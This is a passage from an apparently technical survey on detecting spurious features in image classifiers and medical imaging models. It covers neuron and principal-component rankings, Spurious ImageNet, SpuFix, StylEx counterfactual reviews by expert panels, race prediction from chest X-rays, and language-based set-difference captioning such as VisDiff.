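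Moayeri and colleagues extended each judgement to 260 pictures, a fifth of those in the class. They required at least four of five workers to agree, and 95.3% of the 5,000 pairs passed. Each worker saw only 15 of the 260 pictures, so some of the others may still lack the feature.

The same outputs can rank a whole class. Moayeri and colleagues define the spuriosity of a picture *x* as

(1 / |S|) · Σ (*r*ᵢ(*x*) − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

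where the sum runs over the set S of spurious neurons for the class, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron *i*'s output within the class. If a picture is two standard deviations above average on one spurious neuron and one above on another, its spuriosity is 1.5. For "otter", the pictures at the top of the ranking show otters in water and those at the bottom show otters on land.

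Moayeri and colleagues tested 89 models on the ten highest-ranked and ten lowest-ranked validation pictures in each class. All the models did worse on the low-ranked pictures, by roughly 10 to 30 percentage points. As with the rainy and dry pictures of trams, this comparison is only a first check for reliance on a feature. Retraining only the final layer on the 100 lowest-ranked training pictures of each class reduced the gap to below 5 points, where they had set training to stop. Overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points.

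In about 16% of the classes, models did worse when the feature was prominent. They did 54 points worse on pictures of car wheels when the body of the car was prominent, probably because a car body is also evidence for the classes of car. Many of the top-ranked pictures in such classes had a doubtful label or showed several objects, so people can also use the ranking to find labels that need correcting.

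### Principal components within a class

A ranking by average contribution favours features that most pictures of a class share, and can miss those found in only some. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues therefore looked for features that vary within a class in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023). They multiply each number in the embedding φ(*x*) by its weight for class *k* to get a list ψₖ(*x*). These numbers plus a constant *b*ₖ add up to the class score.

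They then apply principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The directions *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of ψₖ over the training pictures of the class. With ψ̄ₖ as the average list, the contribution of component *l* to the score is

α*ₗ*(*x*) = ⟨1, *v*ₗ⟩ · ⟨ψₖ(*x*) − ψ̄ₖ, *v*ₗ⟩.

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and 1 stands for a list of ones. The second factor measures how far the picture lies from the average in direction *v*ₗ, and the first converts this distance into points of score. The whole score is then

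*f*ₖ(*x*) = Σ α*ₗ*(*x*) + ⟨1, ψ̄ₖ⟩ + *b*ₖ.

In an invented example, ψ has only two numbers, one for a hummingbird and one for a bird feeder, and the constant is zero. The training set has three photographs of a bird alone and one of a bird at a feeder.

| Photograph | Bird | Feeder | Score | α of the feeder component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird alone (three in training) | 4 | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Bird at a feeder (one in training) | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
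| Feeder alone (new) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

On average, the bird contributes 4 to the score in training and the feeder contributes 1. But the bird's contribution never varies, so the first principal component is the feeder. If a real network had five or more neurons for parts of the bird, the top five neurons by average contribution might not include one for the feeder.

A feeder is visible in 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%. Neuhaus and colleagues applied both methods to Singla and Feizi's network. The top five neurons had similar top pictures and did not include the feeder, while the top five components were more varied and included it.

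To choose what to show people, the program takes the 128 components with the most variance. For each, it alters a plain grey image to increase α. It keeps the ten components whose images the network most confidently assigns to the class. If such an image shows a feeder and no bird, the feeder alone may be enough to produce the output "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful when it is enough on its own to produce the class output.

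A machine-learning researcher judged all the components and marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object, the five top training pictures consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps mostly marked it instead of the object. A second person checked the 337 components marked as spurious and rejected 15. Nobody rechecked the others, so it is unknown how many spurious components the researcher missed.

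| | Singla and Feizi | Moayeri and colleagues | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 232 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Features judged | 1,160 neurons | 5,000 neurons | 10,000 components |
| Judges | Five crowd workers per neuron | Five crowd workers per neuron | One researcher, then a check of the positives |
| Judged spurious | 160 | 630 | 322 |
| Classes with a spurious feature | 93 | 357 | 230 |

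The second column includes the results in the first. The third column covers more candidates but has fewer spurious features, as expected from its stricter criteria.

### A feeder without a hummingbird

Singla and Feizi tested how much a classifier relies on a feature by adding random noise to the area that a heatmap marked. For "drake", a male duck, noise on any of the spurious areas, such as the water, lowered the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core areas, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. But over the whole collection, noise on spurious and core areas lowered accuracy about equally. Moayeri and colleagues object that the results depend on the amount of noise, and that some newer models were trained with noisy pictures, which makes them harder to compare.

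Neuhaus and colleagues instead looked for real photographs that contained the feature but not the object. They sorted the nine million pictures in OpenImages, another public collection, by α. A picture qualified if two people agreed that it showed the feature without the object and at least two of four classifiers output the object's class. The result, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 pictures for each of 100 features, including graffiti without a freight car and plants without a koala. Some classifiers output "hummingbird" for bees on a feeder, although "bee" is one of the 1,000 classes.

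The search also showed that the name "bird feeder" was too narrow. Many of the pictures it found for "hummingbird" showed red flowers, which parts of a feeder imitate. The image generated from grey had also looked partly like red flowers. The five training pictures alone would have suggested only the feeder.

A wrong output is weak evidence by itself, because these classifiers must choose one of 1,000 labels and have none for a feeder. The researchers therefore used a score that compares probabilities. For hummingbirds, it is the chance that a random test picture of a real hummingbird gets a higher probability of "hummingbird" than a random picture of a feeder alone. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The adversarially trained network in which they had found the features averaged 0.630 over the 100 classes, and Singla and Feizi's averaged 0.651. Networks trained only on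 ImageNet, without adversarial training, scored between 0.80 and 0.88 in the main comparison, and the best network first trained on a larger collection reached about 0.92.

The pictures had to mislead two classifiers to qualify, so these scores don't measure how often such errors occur in everyday use. A network can also score well and still make many of these errors. One strong network scored 0.93 on "quill", where the spurious feature is handwriting, but output "quill" for more than 70% of the pictures without a quill.

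Models that can answer questions about pictures make such mistakes too. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) asked three of them whether they saw the object in pictures from Spurious ImageNet. The models wrongly answered yes for 9.5% to 12.5% of the pictures with the spurious feature and for 1.2% to 2.2% of those without it. These rates aren't comparable with the classifiers' scores, since a model that answers yes or no doesn't have to choose a class. Naming the strongest misleading feature in the question halved Qwen2-VL's errors but hardly helped Llama-3.2.

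A newer model, Qwen3.5-9B from February 2026, was no better in a related test with ordinary ImageNet pictures from other classes. It reported an object that wasn't there in 18.8% of pictures with a misleading feature and 1.9% of those without one. For Qwen2-VL, the figures were 12.1% and 0.5%. Both models are small, and larger ones might do better, but size alone may not be enough. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reports that larger versions of models like CLIP gained 2.6% in ImageNet accuracy on average. But their accuracy in the worst group fell by 4.2% on car pictures where both the background and nearby objects were misleading.

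### SpuFix

Neuhaus and colleagues also use the components in SpuFix, a repair that needs no retraining. It subtracts α from the class score whenever a spurious component makes a positive contribution. In the invented example, this lowers the score of the feeder alone from 4 to 1, while the bird alone keeps its 4. The bird at the feeder drops from 8 to 5, so the feeder now adds 1 to the bird's score instead of 4.

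For a different network, the program needs no new human labels. It finds the direction in that network's embedding that varies most closely with α over the training pictures of the class, then removes that direction's positive contribution.

| Network | Separation before | Separation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
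| ConvNeXt-L, trained on ImageNet only | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| VOLO-D5, trained on ImageNet only | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| EVA-G, first trained on larger collections | 0.919 | 0.925 | 89.8% | 89.8% |

SpuFix helps the network in which the researchers found the features far more than it helps the other networks. The test might also favour the repair, since both use α. To rule this out, they collected 30 more pictures of feeders, Venetian-style buildings and US flags without using α or any classifier's output. The original network gave the misleading class for 21 of them and the repaired network for 7.

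### What the review costs

Judging features takes much less time than judging pictures. The crowd workers earned about $8 an hour at 10 cents a task, so each judgement took about 45 seconds. The researcher judged all ten components of a class in the same time. The first row of the table is based on the generous assumption that someone could check a photograph in five seconds.

| Review | Decisions | Total time |
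|---|---|---|
| One look at each of 1.3 million pictures | 1,300,000 | 1,806 hours |
| Five crowd votes on each of 5,000 neurons | 25,000 | 313 hours |
| One researcher's judgement of 10,000 components | 10,000 | about 13 hours |

The crowd's 25,000 votes would cost $2,500 at 10 cents each. Checking that the judgements extend to 260 pictures takes another 25,000 votes, but people still make only about one decision for every 26 pictures. The savings matter more for medical images, because the judges may have to be a panel of experts.

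Ranking saves the most work when a feature is rare, because a random sample can easily miss it. A ranking can also place five examples side by side, which makes it easier to notice what they share. But a rare feature adds little to the variance within a class, so it may not be among the 128 components the program examines.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) trained seven people to relabel ImageNet's validation set picture by picture. The set has 50,000 pictures, and the training set is 26 times as large. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the pictures contained objects from more than one class. The team had to revise its instructions repeatedly as new difficulties arose, and began a second pass to apply the final rules.

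Volkov and colleagues' annotators were also marking objects from the 1,000 classes, not looking for features, so they had no label for a bird feeder. A person can correct every label in a data set this way without recording the feature that a classifier relies on. Still, the group's experience supports combining people with programs. In an earlier study of difficult pictures on which GPT-4o and the annotators disagreed, the annotators accepted or incorporated the model's answer about half the time and otherwise rejected it.

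### What the reviewers do not see

People can reject a candidate but can't add one that the program left out. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features at the fourth and fifth ranks than higher up, which suggests that many lie below the fifth. For 46 of the 100 classes in Spurious ImageNet, the neuron method had found no spurious feature.

The judges may also be wrong about the candidates they do see. For a neuron that is important for "Alpine ibex", three workers thought the heatmaps marked the mountain and two thought the animal, so the neuron counts as spurious. Four of the top five neurons for "groom" had very similar top pictures, yet the crowd judged three of them spurious and one core. As with descriptions of grouped errors, a majority decision can hide disagreement about what the pictures have in common.

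Singla and Feizi warn that their method may miss concept-level features such as gender or race, which have no clear location for a heatmap to mark. Moayeri and colleagues found a possible example by comparing pictures at the top and bottom of a ranking. They fitted a new final layer to the adversarially trained network so that it classified hair as blond or brown. For some neurons, the heatmaps marked faces instead of hair, and the people at the top of the ranking appeared to be of a different race from those at the bottom. The researchers didn't alter skin colour alone, so the neurons could be responding partly to lighting or make-up.

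All the candidate features in each project come from one adversarially trained network. Moayeri and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models trained on the same data learn similar features. Across their 89 models, the average correlation between two models' class gaps was 0.69. That is substantial, but one model's gaps still account for only about half of the variation in another's (0.69² ≈ 0.48). Adversarial training also suppresses the kind of imperceptible feature that Ilyas and colleagues found in altered photographs, so people reviewing the candidates are unlikely to find such features, even though an ordinary classifier may rely on them.

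### Replacing the judges

In newer reviews, programs do more of the judging. Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*, analysed the ImageNet training set with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number is then more likely to stand for a single recognisable concept. GPT-4o describes these concepts for human readers, but the program sorts them without using the descriptions.

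To decide whether a concept belongs to a class, the program covers the part of the picture where the concept appears and uses CLIP to measure how much worse the picture then matches the class name. It also measures how well that part alone matches the name. Concepts with a high combined score count as part of the object. The program flags any other concepts that are unusually strong in the class. One finding is that about 75% of the pictures of leatherback turtles show a beach and only 15% were taken underwater.

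ConceptScope can find such an imbalance even when the test set has no turtles away from beaches, but the imbalance doesn't show that a particular classifier relies on beaches. CLIP may also be unreliable for deciding what belongs to a turtle. If it has learned to associate turtles with beaches, covering the sand will worsen the match, and ConceptScope may count the beach as part of the animal.

*BlueGlass* (2025) also uses a sparse autoencoder, but has people interpret the units. They looked at the 64 examples that most strongly activated each unit from an object detector and found a unit that responded to hands, which they considered spurious.

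SpurLens, the tool that Hosseini and colleagues used in their test with Qwen3.5, needs no human judges. GPT-4 lists 32 things that often appear with an object, and for each one an object detector ranks the pictures by how clearly it is present. The program then compares a model's answers at the top and bottom of each ranking and reports the thing that makes the largest difference. People who checked a sample of the detector's results on ImageNet agreed with 90% of them. Starting with names is an advantage, but SpurLens can find only what GPT-4 proposes and the detector can recognise. Before the ranking, GPT-4 removes candidates that would be too hard to detect, such as sunlight.

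## Eye photographs and X-rays read by a panel of experts

Medical images need expert reviewers, because few crowd workers could judge whether a pale line along an eyelid is a sign of disease. Even experts may not know what to look for when a classifier predicts something that doctors can't see. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues therefore showed a panel of experts pairs of images that differ in one respect, along with how the classifier's output changed. The pairs come from StylEx, an image generator introduced in an earlier Google paper, *Explaining in Style* (2021).

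### A generator that preserves the classifier's output

StylEx adapts StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic pictures. An encoder turns a real picture into a list of numbers, and the generator turns that list, together with the classifier's output, back into a picture. A third network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. The classifier itself stays fixed. The encoder and generator learn to minimise

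L_adv + 0.1 · L_rec + 0.1 · L_cls.

L_adv is low when the discriminator mistakes generated pictures for real ones, and L_rec is low when the rebuilt picture resembles the original. L_cls compares the classifier's probabilities for the original (*p*) with those for the rebuilt picture (*q*):

L_cls = Σ *p* · log(*p* / *q*).

If the classifier gives an 80% probability of low haemoglobin for the original picture and 50% for the rebuilt one, this term is about 0.19. If both probabilities are 80%, it is zero.

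A generator trained without the classifier can produce a good likeness and still leave out a small detail that the classifier uses. *Explaining in Style* reports this for photographs of the retina, where such a generator produced only healthy-looking eyes. Changing up to ten of its settings never reversed the classifier's output. When the classifier was included in training, such changes reversed the output for every picture tested.

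### The search for attributes

The settings are 5,952 style coordinates, numbers inside the generator that each tend to control one aspect of the picture. Lang and colleagues skipped the first 2,048, which mostly made coarse and unrealistic changes. Their program raised and lowered each of the others by four standard deviations in 1,000 pictures, 500 from each class, and counted how often the predicted probability changed by more than 0.15, for example from 0.30 to 0.46.

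A coordinate passed if this happened in more than about 10% of the pictures in both classes, or more than about 20% in one. Turning it up and down also had to favour opposite classes, because a coordinate that pushes the output the same way in both directions has probably produced unnatural pictures. These invented results for a low-haemoglobin classifier show how the filter works:

| Coordinate | Normal pictures affected | Low-haemoglobin pictures affected | Up and down favour opposite classes | Passes |
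|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyeliner | 14% | 12% | Yes | Yes |
| Colour of blood vessels | 6% | 23% | Yes | Yes |
| Reflection of the flash | 15% | 4% | Yes | No |
| Blur | 30% | 28% | No | No |

Lang and colleagues adjusted the 10% by hand for each classifier to leave about ten coordinates. The number of attributes found therefore doesn't measure how many features a classifier uses.

For each attribute that passes, the program generates the same picture with the attribute turned up and turned down. *Explaining in Style* uses the example of a classifier for lions and cheetahs, where a heatmap would only mark the eyes, but a counterfactual pair shows the eyes growing and the output changing. The pair also tests whether the classifier relies on the attribute, provided that the generator has changed nothing else. Lang and colleagues use such pictures to find out what a classifier has learned, while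 Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation uses them to retrain it.

Ordinary people can often name the change in a picture. In a user study from *Explaining in Style*, participants described attributes of faces, cats and dogs in one to four words. All but one of the attributes had a word that every participant used, such as "glasses" for the most important attribute of an age classifier. Changes in medical pictures are harder to describe because most people don't know the names of the parts.

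### Eight classifiers and 15 attributes

Lang and colleagues studied eight classifiers. The photographs of the front of the eye came from a screening programme for people with diabetes in Los Angeles, the retina photographs from volunteers in the UK, and the chest X-rays from India and the United States. Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random picture with the label above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

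| Picture | Prediction | Score | Attributes that passed | Attributes the panel discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.873 | 4 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | Poor blood sugar control | 0.702 | 3 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Sex | 0.939 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.708 | 3 | 1 |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.778 | 4 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 0.969 | 8 | 3 |
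| Chest X-ray | Self-reported Black race | 0.961 | 9 | 3 |

They meant to explain only classifiers that scored above roughly 0.8, since a weak classifier may not have learned much worth explaining. Four of the eight scored below that, two of them far below.

The X-ray panel had seven members: a radiologist, two machine-learning engineers, two epidemiologists who study social influences on health, a specialist in how people use computers, and a scientist with experience across several medical fields. For the eye photographs, two ophthalmologists replaced the radiologist. The clinicians first described what changed, and the social scientists added their notes. Everyone then read all the notes and searched the literature before meeting to discuss each attribute.

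The panel didn't have time to discuss all 42 attributes that had passed the filter, so an expert in each field chose which to include, 15 in total. The experts favored attributes whose change was easy to see, looked physiologically plausible, and didn't repeat another attribute. Choosing plausible changes probably raised the share of known medical signs. It may also have removed some confounders, since a classifier's reliance on a confounder often looks implausible at first.

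### Known signs, confounders and possible discoveries

Several attributes were signs that doctors already knew. Spokes in the lens raised the predicted probability of cataract. Wider retinal veins did the same for smoking, narrower retinal arteries for high blood pressure, less visible vessels on the white of the eye for low haemoglobin, and an enlarged left side of the heart for an abnormal X-ray. Nobody had given the program these signs, so finding them is good evidence that it can separate real medical features.

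Other attributes were probably confounders. Thicker, denser eyeliner on the upper eyelid raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. Darker X-rays raised the predicted probability of an abnormality, and the panel attributed this to portable machines. Hospital staff use these machines at the bedside of patients too ill to stand, and the exposure varies more than it does in a radiology room.

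Lang and colleagues call the second of these confounders "underexposure" in their abstract and "over-exposure" in their results, where they add that the images are darker. The journal version, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024), has the same contradiction. More radiation makes an X-ray darker, so "over-exposure" fits their description. Someone who relied on the abstract might wrongly check a data set for images that are too pale.

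The possible discoveries were even less certain. A paler eyelid edge raised the predicted probability of poor blood sugar control, perhaps because a disease of the oil glands in the eyelid is more common in people with diabetes. In retina photographs, more visible blood vessels in the choroid, the layer behind the retina, raised the predicted probability that the person was male. Lang and colleagues list differences between the sexes in these photographs as previously unknown, but they also report that earlier research had suggested the opposite relationship. The panel suspected that short-sightedness or pigmentation was distributed differently among the men and women in this collection, so the difference may be due to another confounder.

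### Why eyeliner required knowledge of people

The machine-learning researchers described the low-haemoglobin attribute as "eye makeup". A medical expert pointed out that women wear more makeup than men and tend to have less haemoglobin, so the classifier may have been using eyeliner as a sign of sex. Other members noted that the change was in black eyeliner, and that the result might differ for people with darker skin or eyeliner of another colour. The same attribute also raised the classifier's predicted probability that the person was female, which supports the medical expert's explanation.

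The eyeliner and the pale eyelid edge are both changes in brightness along an eyelid, and both affect a prediction about the blood. Nothing in the pixels shows that a person drew the eyeliner. The panel treated the eyeliner as a confounder and the pale edge as a possible sign of disease because its members knew about cosmetics and glands. Even this distinction was tentative, since their notes on the pale edge also mention make-up and other products as possible causes. Make-up had also made it hard to interpret the classifiers of dating photographs.

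### Checks on the panel's explanations

The counterfactual pairs are evidence that the classifier responds to eyeliner, but they do not explain why eyeliner is associated with low haemoglobin. The panel's explanations were hypotheses, and Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a Google article with the same title as the study, stress that the method does not establish causes. The researchers checked two of the panel's explanations against the data.

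One attribute was a pale ring around the cornea that becomes more common with age. A thicker ring lowered the classifier's predicted probability of poor blood sugar control. Blood sugar control also tends to worsen with age, and the medical experts had expected a thicker ring to go with worse control before they learned the direction of the effect. Researchers who knew the data suggested that the screening programme had referred patients with severe eye disease elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were relatively healthy. Plots of blood sugar and eye disease against age supported this explanation.

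In the X-rays, a higher collarbone position relative to the lungs lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. Collarbones often look higher in pictures from portable machines. The panel expected Black patients to have more of these pictures, because studies had found that they were hospitalised more often. In that case, higher collarbones should have raised the probability. But a count showed that 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays had the front-to-back view typical of portable machines, compared with 75.9% of White patients' X-rays. Portable machines could therefore explain the result in this data set.

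Both times, the experts had a plausible explanation for the opposite of what the classifier did, and later found one for what it did. If a panel can explain either direction, its explanation is weak evidence until someone checks it against data. Researchers could test the panel by reversing some attributes, or including some that don't affect the classifier, and seeing whether the explanations sound just as convincing. For the eyeliner, they could compare haemoglobin levels in women of similar age who do and don't wear it. The levels should be about the same if eyeliner is only a sign of sex and age. The panel also suggested repeating the analysis separately for men and women.

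### What the generator can miss or merge

A search that changes one coordinate at a time will miss features whose individual effects are small. In *Explaining in Style*, changing up to ten attributes reversed the output of a cat-and-dog classifier for only 25% of pictures, while changing 40 reversed it for 94%. Some of those 40 might each have an effect below a threshold such as 0.15.

One coordinate can also change two things at once. If the eyelashes thickened along with the eyeliner, a pair of pictures couldn't show which change affected the classifier. The retina finding may have this problem, since Lang and colleagues describe it in one place as more visible blood vessels and in another as a difference in pigmentation. Less pigment would make the vessels easier to see.

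Lang and colleagues also found attributes that the experts could see changing but could not clearly describe or explain. The researchers expect StyleGAN to struggle with photographs of skin, because it works best on standardised pictures and these vary in background, lighting and camera position.

Newer generators produce more convincing images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models* (2025) reports that eye specialists could hardly distinguish its altered images from real ones. This removes one reason to distrust pairs of original and altered images, but a realistic altered image can still differ from the original in more than one feature.

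### Race prediction from X-rays

More attributes passed the filter for the classifier of self-reported race than for any of the others, but they don't identify what it uses. Besides the collarbones, the panel discussed more conspicuous bones, which raised the predicted probability that a patient was Black, and larger upper lungs, which lowered it. The panel considered lung size a likely confounder. Denser bones look more conspicuous, but the panel warned against treating any difference in bone density as biological, since nutrition and surroundings may contribute and race is a social category.

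Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, had already tried much more extensively to explain such predictions. Radiologists generally believe that they can't identify a patient's race from an X-ray, but the researchers' classifiers scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, and at least 0.96 on X-rays from other hospitals. Other classifiers scored 0.81 on mammograms and 0.91 on hand X-rays.

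They then tested possible explanations one at a time:

| Possible explanation | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | Predict race from it alone | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predict race from the diagnoses alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | Predict race from these alone | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Bone density | Remove the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94 to 0.96 |

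Gichoya and colleagues couldn't trace the information about race to one part of the picture either. When they divided X-rays into nine squares, a single square was usually enough to predict race almost as well as the whole picture. The classifier still did well when they filtered out everything except fine detail, even though the radiologists among them could no longer tell that the result was an X-ray. Reducing X-rays to 4 × 4 pixels lowered the score but left it above chance.

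These tests make it unlikely that any one of the suspected features explains the predictions. They are weaker evidence against a combination, which Gichoya and colleagues acknowledge could be partly responsible. If *n* cues are independent, normally distributed and equally informative, their combined score is

Φ( √*n* · Φ⁻¹(*s*) ),

where *s* is the score of one cue and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Ten cues that each score 0.61 would together score 0.81, and 40 would score 0.96. Real cues overlap, so it would take more of them, but a classifier can use thousands of numbers.

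Removing a feature also shows only whether the classifier needs it. If bones and soft tissue both contain information about race, a classifier can do well without either one and still use both when they are available. Gichoya and colleagues add that some bone may have remained visible after they removed the brightest parts. Disease may also matter more than the table suggests, because a classifier trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored only 0.75. However, balancing the data may have left fewer pictures for training.

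### How staff take and process the X-rays

Gichoya and colleagues assumed that two of their collections came from hospitals that X-rayed all patients in the same way, presumably regardless of race. The count by Lang and colleagues casts doubt on this for the one from Boston, where the front-to-back view was more common for White patients than for Black patients. Based on the same count, the view alone would be a poor guide to race, distinguishing Black patients from all others with a score of only about 0.53.

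Later research has looked for such differences more systematically. W. Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) concludes that the way staff take X-rays affects how well a classifier recognises race, and that correcting for this reduces underdiagnosis bias. The study examined the view, among other factors, so it partly follows up the panel's hypothesis about the collarbones. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, describe technical settings such as the view as major contributors to race prediction.

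Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether race can be predicted without the physical structure in an X-ray, using only counts of how many pixels had each shade of grey. According to Sutariya and Petersen, these counts are enough. At least part of the information about race is therefore a pixel-level pattern that no heatmap could outline. The counts alone don't show whether the shades differ because of patients' bodies, the machines or the later processing.

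In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a program that describes differences between sets of X-rays, and they also attribute race prediction to how staff take the X-rays, not to anatomy. The program's first answer was right in only 47% of their benchmark cases, so this is another hypothesis to test. By 2026, the X-ray settings were the best-supported part of the explanation, but researchers had not identified all the features involved.

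### Whether diagnostic classifiers use race

Gichoya and colleagues trained their classifiers to predict race. They feared that classifiers trained to detect disease might use the same information, and that this could explain why some of them wrongly label Black patients healthy more often than White patients. Later evidence suggests that disease classifiers use this information little, if at all. Sutariya and Petersen report that the embeddings of classifiers trained to detect a single disease contain about as much information on race as those of a network trained on everyday photographs, so learning to detect disease seems to have added little.

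The differences in error rates may also have other causes. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023), by Ben Glocker and colleagues, compares errors before and after balancing the test patients by race, age and how common each disease was. After balancing, the difference for healthy X-rays disappeared in one collection, but smaller differences remained for fluid around the lungs.

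Sutariya and Petersen tested whether they could further reduce the information about race. They trained a network to detect 11 conditions, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its embeddings. This layer scored 0.639 on X-rays from the same hospital and 0.623 on X-rays from another. Cropping the X-rays to a rectangle around the lungs lowered the score at the second hospital to 0.593 and hardly affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything outside the area around the lungs lowered it to 0.566, but the score for diagnosis fell from 0.742 to 0.696. Neither method made much difference at the first hospital.

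A diagnosis may not depend on everything in the embedding, so Sutariya and Petersen also compared diagnostic scores between racial groups. With cropping, the average difference fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at the second hospital but rose slightly at the first, from 0.033 to 0.035.

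## Describing the difference between two sets of images in words

Set difference captioning is the task of comparing two sets of images, A and B, and describing something that is true more often in A. To study a classifier, A might be the images it gets wrong and B the ones it gets right. Language models can now write these descriptions. Previously, the experts who noticed the eyeliner had to describe each change themselves, and Domino could only choose the best match from a prepared list of phrases.

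### VisDiff

Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced VisDiff in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*. VisDiff proposes differences from a small sample of the images, then checks them on the full sets. They adapted this design from D3 and D5, two programs that used language models to describe differences between collections of text.

VisDiff picks 20 random pictures from each set. The captioning model BLIP-2 writes a caption for each picture, and GPT-4, which receives the 40 captions but not the pictures, lists possible differences between the sets. VisDiff repeats this with new samples and pools the lists.

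A ranker then scores each proposal. For a picture *x* and a proposal *y* with CLIP embeddings *e*(*x*) and *e*(*y*), it computes the cosine similarity,

*v*(*x*, *y*) = *e*(*x*) · *e*(*y*) / ( |*e*(*x*)| · |*e*(*y*)| ).

A proposal's score is the chance that a random picture from A is more similar to it than a random picture from B. Suppose the similarities to "snowy street" are 0.31, 0.28 and 0.22 in A, and 0.25, 0.20 and 0.18 in B. The picture from A has the higher similarity in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the score is 0.89. A score of 0.5 means no difference. VisDiff discards proposals for which the difference isn't statistically significant.

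To test the program, Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, which has 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. For 150 of these, GPT-4 wrote pairs of descriptions, and the researchers collected 100 pictures for each description from a web search. One easy pair is dogs playing in a park and cats playing in a park. A hard one is people practising yoga in the mountains and people meditating there. The other 37 pairs compare ordinary ImageNet photographs with drawings, sculptures and other renditions, or with versions that a program had altered in style, weather or time of day.

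GPT-4 also marked the answers, giving half a point for a partial match. VisDiff's first answer scored 88% on the easy pairs, 75% on the medium ones and 61% on the hard ones. The best of its top five answers scored 99%, 86% and 80%. A method that subtracted one set's average embedding from the other's and turned the result into words scored 12% on the hard pairs.

With real sets, a description is rarely true of every image in one and none in the other. When the researchers swapped 30% of the images between sets A and B, so that such a description became true of 70% of A and 30% of B, the first-answer score on the hard pairs fell from 63% to 49%.

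VisDiff also compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a later collection that was meant to resemble it but on which classifiers do worse. The top description of ImageNetV2 was "photos taken from Instagram". ImageNet's pictures all date from before 2012, while some of ImageNetV2's date from 2012 to 2014, when Instagram was growing quickly. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that this shift may have contributed to the lower accuracy, but did not test it.

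### ImageSet2Text

VisDiff captions each picture separately, so a caption may leave out a detail that matters only when many pictures share it. *ImageSet2Text* (Riccio, Galati and colleagues, 2025) builds up a description of a whole set by asking questions. The program picks ten random pictures, uses a language model to ask the same question about each one, such as what colours the desert has, and condenses the answers into a hypothesis, such as "the desert is golden yellow".

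WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from general to specific, provides broader versions of the hypothesis, such as "warm colour". The program uses CLIP to check these versions on the whole set, starting with the broadest, and keeps the most specific one that fits at least 80% of the pictures. The next question is based on that answer. For one set of paintings, the final description includes portraits, 17th-century clothing in dark and earthy tones, and ruffled collars.

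To compare two sets, Riccio and colleagues described each set separately and gave VisDiff these descriptions in place of its captions. The first-answer scores rose to 90%, 77% and 66%. The five-point gain on the hard pairs amounts to only two or three of the 50 pairs. In a user study, 198 people rated the descriptions higher for clarity (4.29 out of 5) than for accuracy (3.76).

The 80% rule makes the program a poor choice for finding rare confounders. The source tag was on only about a fifth of the horse photographs, so the program could not have included it in the description of the class.

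### Pedestrians in Boston and Singapore

*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (Truetsch, Hauser and colleagues, 2026) adapts VisDiff to street scenes, which contain too many objects for one caption. The program cuts out each road user with some of its surroundings and marks the road user with a red box. It then compares sets of these cut-outs, using a vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, to propose the differences.

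Their benchmark, AD-Diff Bench, has 180 pairs of image sets from web searches and 140 from driving data. They selected 60 of the driving pairs using existing human labels and 80 using CLIP. The table gives first-answer scores.

| How the program proposes differences | Web pictures | Driving data, human labels | Driving data, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the pictures, then a ranker | 73% | 56% | 64% |
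| From captions, then a ranker | 70% | 60% | 63% |
| From average embeddings, then a ranker | 33% | 20% | 41% |
| From the pictures, without a ranker | 64% | 53% | 49% |

Proposing differences from captions no longer has a clear advantage over proposing them directly from the pictures, probably because newer models accept many pictures at once. When Dunlap and colleagues tried using the pictures directly, they had to fit all 40 into one grid.

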